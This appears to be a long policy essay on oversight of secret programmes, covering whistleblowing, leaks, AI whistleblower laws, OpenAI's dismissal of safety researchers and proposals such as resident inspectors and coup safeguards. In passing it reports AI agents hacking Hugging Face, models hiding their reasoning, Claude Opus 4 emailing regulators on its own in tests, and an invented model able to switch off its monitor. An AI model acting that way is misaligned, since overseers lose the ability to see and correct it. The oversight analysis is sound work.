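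Sagar's argument applies well to the list of trusted partners, because voters could not check a secret list against the criteria even if Congress had approved sensible ones. The argument applies less well to the framework's legal authority. People can judge whether a statute permits these reviews without knowing about hacking or foreign spies, as the dispute over the NSA's telephone records showed once the legal theory became public. Thompson's standard is therefore most useful for general rules, while Sagar's doubts apply mainly to decisions about particular companies.

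### Two courts and one security claim

Judges have already had to decide whether one national security claim was genuine, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of Claude. When talks over those limits failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might endanger government systems. Anthropic brought one case in a district court in California and another in a federal appeals court.

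On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She rejected the government's argument that the company might keep secret "backdoor" access to models it had supplied, finding that it had no such access and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also found the government's behaviour inconsistent. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Officials were still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. She also concluded that they had denied it proper notice.

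She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. Anthropic also lost its argument that the government had violated the separation of powers.

Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the parallel designation because Anthropic could influence its own models. Lin had rejected similar reasoning, but both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation was still in force in mid-November.

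The split gives Sagar some support, since judges looking at the same dispute disagreed about whether the danger was real. But Lin did not simply defer to officials. She could compare their stated reason with what they said and did at the time, because she had emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a senior Pentagon official, and officials had attacked the company in public. The judge in Protect Democracy's case can ask to read the seven-page framework in private, but its text may reveal very little about why officials wanted to hide it.

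## Can insiders who speak out make up for weak oversight?

Judges and legislators who cannot inspect a secret programme sometimes learn about it from someone who works in it. In August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint about a telephone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. The officer had not heard the call, but more than half a dozen officials had passed on parts of the story. The complaint went to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who found it credible. When the acting intelligence director did not forward it to Congress within the seven days the law allowed, Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed. They demanded it, and the House impeached Trump that December. The Senate acquitted him, and in April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson.

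The warning led to oversight because someone saw a problem, understood it, found a person who could lawfully receive the warning and convinced him, and he then acted. If any of these steps had failed, the warning would not have led to oversight.

Compartmentation mostly prevents people from seeing and understanding the wider work they are part of. The CIA officer could assemble the story because colleagues talked. A worker at Oak Ridge in 1944 could complain about wasteful housing but had no idea what the factories made. Understanding may also take legal knowledge. An NSA technician who saw telephone records arriving in 2010 could not judge whether the collection was lawful without reading a secret court order.

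Classification limits whom an insider can tell, since the listener needs a clearance too. Roy Woodruff could not explain to a reporter what was wrong with Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser. Confidentiality agreements similarly limit whom insiders can tell about unclassified work. In September 2026 the Trump administration was considering a large expansion of such agreements in federal agencies (Wagner 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Fear of dismissal can silence even insiders who could lawfully tell someone. Reporting anonymously reduces the risk of dismissal, but it also removes one of Lupia and McCubbins's reasons to believe an informant, which is a visible willingness to accept personal harm.

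### Protected disclosures and leaks

A disclosure is protected when the law covers both the type of information and the person who receives it, and the employer may not punish whoever makes it. A leak gives information to someone who has no authority to receive it. Either can sometimes go to a journalist. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save on hotels. The government fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that his disclosure qualified for protection because only an agency's regulations, not a statute, had prohibited it.

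MacLean's information was sensitive but unclassified. An official who gives a reporter classified information can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, and courts have not let defendants argue that the public benefited. POGO's *In Defense of National Security Whistleblowers* describes a "public accountability defense" that the law professor Yochai Benkler has proposed to change that.

### What could Snowden have done instead?

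Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor, at an NSA site in Hawaii. He could have complained to the NSA's inspector general or the Defense Department's, and a 1998 law let contractors take complaints from there to the congressional intelligence committees. That law did not forbid reprisals, and a 2012 presidential directive that protected intelligence employees did not clearly cover contractors. Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked whether executive orders could override statutes.

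He also knew what had happened to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained about waste and surveillance to his superiors, inspectors general and congressional staff before he spoke to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped all ten charges when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

Even a safe channel would probably have achieved little against the bulk collection of telephone records. Snowden would have been reporting it to the surveillance court and the intelligence committees, which had already accepted it. Publication informed voters and ordinary judges, who had not known about it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them. The order Snowden leaked named a Verizon company that served the American Civil Liberties Union,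 which could therefore sue. Its case led to the 2015 ruling that the collection was unlawful.

The harm from Snowden's leaks is harder to measure. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to anyone's privacy. Some of the resulting stories described spying on foreign governments, which broke no American law. Officials said terrorists had changed how they communicated, but the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't check it. The Justice Department charged Snowden in June 2013, and he has lived in Russia since then. The case for publishing the telephone order is strong, but it does not justify taking the other documents.

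In 2018 Congress banned retaliation against employees of intelligence contractors but left enforcement to the president. The two main laws that protect other contractors' employees, including when they speak to Congress, still exclude the intelligence agencies, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. The order doesn't change employees' rights, but managers may not know how to treat someone who has spoken to a committee.

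### Why governments tolerate leaks

Prosecutions like Drake's were long rare. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in 96 years, eight of them under President Obama, although every modern president had condemned leaking. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to identify and that trials risk exposing more secrets. Pozen thinks this is only part of the answer, and argues that senior officials could stop many more leaks but choose not to because leaks are useful to them.

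Leaks help make "plants", anonymous disclosures that the White House has authorised, believable. If nobody else ever leaked, readers would recognise every anonymous story as the official line, so officials need some real leaks to keep the source uncertain. Many disclosures fall between leaks and plants, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For years officials anonymously described drone strikes in Pakistan to reporters, while the CIA told a court that it could neither confirm nor deny having records about such strikes. Leaks also spread information among agencies that classification keeps apart, and they placate journalists and legislators who might otherwise demand more openness.

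Sagar (2013), who doubts that outsiders can tell justified secrecy from abuse, replied that legal, technological and political limits explain the leaks better. Some later evidence supports him. By 2017 prosecutions of leakers had risen enough to alarm ACS (2017), a liberal lawyers' group. One likely reason for the rise is that computers made leakers easier to trace. That year Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a news site a report on Russian election hacking, and the FBI identified her partly because only six people had printed it.

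If Pozen is right, the leaks most likely to go unpunished are those that powerful officials want or can live with. The public benefits only incidentally, and has no reason to expect a leak about the programme that most needs scrutiny. Rank seems to matter too. White House aides and cabinet officials leak routinely, according to the Hudson Institute's *Secrecy, Leaks, and Selective Prosecution*. *The ship of state will always leak*, a journalist's article in The Week, adds that the risk to junior sources encourages reporters to cultivate people who feel immune. Winner received more than five years in prison, while David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave notebooks of highly classified material to his biographer, received probation. The cases differ, however, because the biographer did not publish the secrets.

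Governments have also chosen not to prosecute some damaging leaks. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told the *New York Times* about warrantless wiretapping and was never charged. But neither he nor anyone in his position since could count on that outcome before contacting a reporter.

### Who protects staff at AI companies?

Most secrets at AI companies are commercial, so staff who reveal them have more reason to fear dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of their shares than prosecution under the Espionage Act. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI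 and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers the signatories worried about were legal.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap, and legislators in Washington and Brussels have taken broader approaches.

| | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
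|---|---|---|---|
| California, safety staff | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California, other staff | All employees | Breaches of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
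| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, the company |
| European Union | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, public authorities and sometimes the public |

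Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final amendment removed them, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. The special protection for safety staff also applies only at companies that have trained a model above the law's computing threshold. As of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly done so, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

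SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic only if it threatens harm above the law's casualty or damage threshold in a single incident, and in one of three ways. The FindLaw text lists expert help with weapons such as biological ones, certain crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. The law might therefore not cover an engineer who expects a model to help a human hacker shut down a power grid. LawAI fears that such a high and uncertain threshold will deter people from reporting at all.

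The law is stronger on what happens inside a company. The biggest developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform directors every quarter, except any director accused in the complaint. According to the FindLaw text, if an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous complainant. The attorney general also has no clear duty to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a valid warning to that office could lead to no action.

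The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support, would use the lower standard of a "substantial and specific danger" that already applies to federal employees. In June 2026 he tried to attach nearly identical text to the annual defence bill. In late September he sought unanimous consent to pass the act itself, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January.

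In the EU, staff can report suspected breaches of the AI Act through a confidential tool run by the European Commission's AI Office. EU law also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger, or when an authority has failed to act in time. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for going public. But an engineer working in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the EU rules against a Californian employer.

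### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. All three wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that models produce as they work, which lets people check what a model is doing. Balesni had argued inside the company for an agreement among developers not to build models that hide this reasoning. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and he had raised concerns inside the company that METR would not get enough access.

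On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher working on METR's inquiry, and wanted to see the three employees' messages to him. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on the app Signal to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

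OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said in a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

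The researchers say they never received a written explanation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he sent. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

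Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has chosen not to publish the evidence they would need. The company did have a leak to investigate, and an employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from outside scrutiny. Two weeks after their letter, OpenAI announced that it had let METR and Redwood Research test its safety systems from inside, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings.

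SB 53 would not fit their case well. It does not protect conversations with METR's staff, because METR is a private organisation and not one of the recipients the law covers. It might protect concerns the three raised with managers, but only if they reasonably believed those concerns involved a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

The firings discourage other staff from raising concerns, regardless of who is right. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In their letter, the researchers asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

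A warning can also convince many people but lead to little action. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack helped persuade Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, to resign publicly and warn that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The heads of several AI companies soon called for slower development. But the president called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House had one week left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

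### Fewer people to give a warning

If AI systems take over research and security work, fewer people will be in a position to notice a problem. Nobody seems to have measured how this would affect warnings, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Before her dismissal, Wang had joined 1,385 others in a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies. Suppose that 9% of employees would object publicly to something dangerous, and that they are spread at random across teams. A team of 50 would then include at least one of them about 99% of the time, compared with about 38% for a team of five.

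The real odds are probably worse, because signing a petition with a thousand colleagues takes less courage than reporting an employer alone. Managers who choose a team of five can also avoid people likely to object.

AI systems might give some warnings themselves. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about wrongdoing in fictional test scenarios when its instructions encouraged bold action. But a model can misread an innocent situation, and a company that disliked such reports could train its models not to make them.

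AI agents also leave transcripts, which investigators can search, unlike an employee's memory. METR and Redwood Research used transcripts to reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack, but they could do so only because OpenAI handed them over and the agents had written down much of their reasoning. Korbak and Balesni feared that future models would not write theirs down.

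## How could oversight be extended, and at what cost?

Most proposals for stronger oversight would require companies to do what OpenAI did voluntarily when it shared its agents' transcripts with investigators. Governments have tried nearly all the basic methods in other fields but have applied few of them to AI companies.

| Requirement | Proposal | Tried elsewhere | AI companies, December 2026 |
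|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Registers of large projects | Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens | New York, from January 2027 |
| Knowledge | Regular reports on internal use | Banks' quarterly reports to regulators | California, since January 2026 |
| Knowledge | Public lists of what is secret | Indexes of withheld records in lawsuits | Voluntary, in some outside reviews |
| Access | Resident inspectors, or auditors in secure rooms | Nuclear plants and large banks | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
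| Competence | Technical staff for legislatures | Congress and the British Parliament | General science advisers only |
| Action | Power to stop a project | Reactors, aircraft and drug trials | European Union; no dedicated American law |
| Action | Expiry dates on secrecy | Classified government records | On paper only |

### Learning that a project exists

The federal government started to build a register of large AI projects and then stopped. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about models they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and about large clusters of computers. A rule proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter and to include training planned for the next six months, so officials would have learned of some models before training began. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day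 he returned to office, and the rule never took effect.

A register needs a threshold, and computing power is a rough one. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research on improvements that developers add after training, such as better prompts and software tools. Most of them raised performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training would have, often for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model could therefore stay below a legal threshold and still match one above it. Registering companies, as New York will, partly avoids this problem because officials can then ask about all of a company's models.

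California already requires reports on internal use, but these depend heavily on the goodwill of whoever writes them. A determined company could probably game any required format without much difficulty, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi. The post notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy.

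A public list of withheld material is less burdensome than either. It turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because outsiders learn that there is something to ask about without learning the details. Since 2007 the intelligence agencies have had to publish their total budget, but not what they spend it on. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says at the start that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR would risk its reputation if that statement were false.

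Such lists can't cover everything. An entry for a uranium weapon in the 1944 budget would have revealed to Germany most of what the Army was trying to hide. But few secrets would be given away by disclosing that they exist, and a legislature could leave those few off.

### Could openness make a race more dangerous?

Publishing more about AI is not always safer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered separately openness about a developer's science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in the short and long run. Sharing science and code also helps people in the short run, because more of them can use the results. But it keeps rival developers close, and a leader with rivals just behind may be unable to pause for safety work. Openness about capabilities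 could have the same effect.

Bostrom had earlier built a simple model of such a race with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Each team has some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up, the more likely a disaster is. Suppose the leader has 0.9, its rival has 0.7, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If both know these numbers, the leader can give up just under 0.2 and still win, which in this model leaves about an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival had only 0.3, the leader could give up nearly 0.6, and the chance would fall to about 40%.

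Real companies have other motives, and can often guess how far their rivals have got. Bostrom also saw a large benefit in openness because it makes it harder for one small group to monopolise AI. His analysis supports giving a regulator more information than the public gets, at least about training methods. The risk is that the regulator would hear only from the companies, much as the surveillance court heard only from the government about telephone records.

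### Inspectors who stay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each site normally has at least two. They watch tests and repairs, read maintenance records and talk to the operators. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The NRC normally moves inspectors after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they watch.

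Inspectors can still miss things. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Rust-coloured deposits had been visible on the lid two years earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which NRC staff wanted it inspected, largely to save the owner money. The chairman disputed that, but the agency certainly knew enough to order an earlier shutdown.

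Two AI companies now allow a voluntary version. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. METR's six-person team at Anthropic has the fullest access so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest will do narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

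OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months there examining whether training encourages models to undermine their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, another evaluator, will send a team for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training, and their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

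Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo may interview. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. The post welcomes the assessments but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly describe the limits on its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not check.

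The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chooses its own inspectors, and a plant's owner can't dismiss them. An AI company invites its evaluators, negotiates their terms and can decline to renew them, which makes it easier for the company to capture them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, which includes owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should evaluate it.

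Staffing is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

Every outsider who learns a trade secret is another person someone could steal it from. Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR partly because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

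A secure room reduces this risk, because auditors can read documents and run tests on the company's premises without taking anything away. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its rules. But a company that controls the room and the computers may be able to see what its auditors are looking for. The CIA used this kind of control to monitor the Senate's investigators.

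### A model that nobody outside can use

An invented example shows how much difference these methods might make. A company finishes training a model on 15 January, and from 1 February its engineers use it for most of their work. On 10 April a tester discovers that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. The company corrects the problem as well as it can and releases the model on 15 July.

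Suppose that quarterly reports are due 30 days after each quarter ends, and that officials keep them confidential.

| | No rules | Quarterly reports | Resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator learns of the model | 15 July | 30 April | Before 15 January |
| Regulator learns of the tester's discovery | Perhaps never | 30 July | Within days, if the inspector hears of it |
| Public learns of the model | 15 July | 15 July | 15 July |

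With no rules, the model stays inside the company for 181 days. During that time, employees know about it, and perhaps some investors or officials the company chooses to tell, but everyone else can learn of it only through a leak.

Under quarterly reporting, the regulator learns of the end of training 105 days after it happens. The discovery on 10 April falls in the second quarter, so the regulator learns of it 111 days later, when customers have already had the model for two weeks. The average delay for an event on a random day is about 75 days, with about 45 days until the quarter ends and another 30 until the report is filed. Monthly reports with the same filing time would cut the average to 45 days but require eight more reports a year. A duty to report serious incidents immediately would work better, provided that the legal definition of an incident covered discoveries made in tests.

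A resident inspector would have known about the training run while it was under way. The more widely staff discuss the discovery, the more likely the inspector is to hear of it. An inspector who reads a random fifth of the company's test reports has an 89% chance of seeing it if ten reports mention it, but only a 20% chance if one does. Managers who wanted to hide the problem could tell the tester to write it down only once. The inspector would then need a colleague of the tester to report it, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters even in a company with many auditors.

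An inspector who learns of the problem in April can't solve it alone. The regulator needs the power to make the company restrict internal use during the investigation, and someone able to judge whether the repair worked. The public hears nothing before July under any of these systems unless the regulator publishes something.

### Expert staff for legislators

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. Its permanent staff of about 140 worked with outside advisers and produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

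In April 1984, four months after Edward Teller told the White House that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a study of such weapons by Ashton Carter, a physicist and future defence secretary who had seen the classified research. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect missile defence was too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the OTA withdraw the paper, but the office had other experts review it and stood by it. Congress thus had a competent outside opinion three years before the American Physical Society published its study. It kept paying for missile defence anyway, since advisers can't make legislators act on their doubts.

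Studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often took more than a year, and members of Congress complained that they arrived too late to affect a vote. Some Republicans also suspected the office of favouring Democrats. After Republicans won Congress in 1994 on a promise to cut spending, they closed the OTA, saving about $22 million a year. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought members could talk to scientists directly. But officials who had talked directly to the physicist Edward Teller would have had trouble judging from those conversations how many of his colleagues disagreed with him.

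The GAO has since taken over part of the work. It began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which grew to more than 100 people. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and charities pay for engineers to spend a year or so in congressional offices. *Politico* reported in 2023 that a donor with ties to AI companies was funding some of these fellows, so they may have a conflict of interest. Congress never repealed the 1972 law and could reopen the OTA just by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The British Parliament has kept a similar, much smaller office since 1989.

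Reviving the OTA would be one of the cheapest of these reforms. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, over three times the OTA's last annual budget without adjusting for inflation. Money for independent expertise exists, but so far it has gone mostly to groups that need a company's permission to see anything. A new OTA would need permission too, unless Congress also gave it a right of access.

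### The power to stop

Legislators can stop a government programme by refusing to fund it. In 2003 Congress did this to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But it kept funding some of the tools for foreign intelligence through a classified part of the budget, and the *National Journal* reported in 2006 that several had moved to the NSA. Even this power works badly if most members can't see where the money goes next, and it has little effect on a company with private investors.

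Stopping a company means blocking a release or restricting internal use. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. The United States has no law designed for this, and officials used export controls to try to restrict Anthropic's models in June. That month Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. Under his plan, according to The Decoder, a government agency could block or withdraw models that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He said in Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) that he wanted this power to be narrow.

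Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI. Some legislators would go further by requiring a "kill switch" or banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of these proposals is law. thezvi agrees with much of Amodei's outline but objects that the major companies already test their models, and that what matters is what happens when a model fails.

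Regulators who know about a problem do not always act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Bullock and colleagues describe a computer system that identified fake companies for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results. A law on AI could require the regulator to answer an inspector's warning in writing by a fixed date.

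The obvious drawback of a power to stop is delay. A company that finishes a model every month or two would spend at least half its time under review if each review took 30 days. Some delays would be harmful, such as making hospitals wait for a model that could find flaws in their software. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Resident inspectors reduce the delay because they can study a model while the company is still training it.

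Partisan misuse is harder to prevent. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the head of any new agency with the power to license AI, and could press the head to delay a critic's product. A federal judge has already found that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them. Written reasons, short deadlines and a right of appeal would help. So would sending inspectors' findings to both parties in Congress, because each would have a motive to expose favouritism by the other. Courts can also act after the event, even without a licensing system. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that its attorney general said showed a loss of control.

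If secrecy expires on a set date, officials have to justify extending it. Since the 1990s, American rules have required most government secrets to be declassified automatically after 25 years, with exceptions. Presidents can postpone such deadlines. A 1992 law set October 2017 as the date for releasing the last files on President Kennedy's assassination, but Presidents Trump and Biden kept postponing the release of some of them until 2025. A much shorter period would make sense for AI, since a training method may be obsolete within two years. Nobody seems to have tried setting a date for the redactions in an AI audit to expire.

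### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* addresses a harder problem, which is how to restrain people who control both the AI and the information about it. It recommends that companies publish rules for how their models behave, including one requiring them to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant a hidden loyalty in another model. Companies would also record and review how staff use AI internally, because a plot might look innocent in any single conversation. Part of this already exists in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which forbids them to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power. That constitution covers only models for general use, not Anthropic's specialised ones.

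Auditors would then check that a model follows the rules. Forethought thinks they need its training data, the code that trained it and the history of changes to that code, since a hidden loyalty may be far easier to find there than in the model's answers. Several people would have to approve any access to a version without safeguards. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could tell if someone had altered the model. These precautions have to bind the chief executive as well as junior staff. They would slow ordinary research, because engineers adjust models all the time and each adjustment is a possible way around the rules.

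Forethought's advice on sharing access depends on what an AI system can do:

- Several government bodies would oversee military systems, but few people would have access to them.
- Organisations that defend important computer networks would get hacking abilities first.
- A company's staff and auditors would share its best AI for doing AI research.
- Strategic advice would go to the public where that is safe, and otherwise to company staff, auditors, every political party and foreign governments.

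Wider sharing prevents one person from having abilities that nobody else can match, but gives thieves more targets.

Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect every system. The Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, though mainly to get better technology. Using several suppliers costs more, and it gives less protection if they all build on the same model.

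The last safeguard applies if a government merges the leading AI projects into one. A merger could reduce racing between developers and improve security, but outsiders would have no comparable AI to check the project with. Forethought therefore proposes that courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments oversee it. Several organisations would sell access to its models, and no official could make the main decisions alone. The proposal is untested because no such project exists.

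An ambitious leader could abolish many of these rules. Forethought replies that some can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also argues that even powerful people should want these protections, since none of them knows who will end up in a position to take over. That last argument is least likely to persuade someone already well ahead.

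### The narrow corridor

Most of these proposals give the state more power over research, and the state can misuse it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A licensing law for AI could lead to similar disputes over what researchers may write or students may build.

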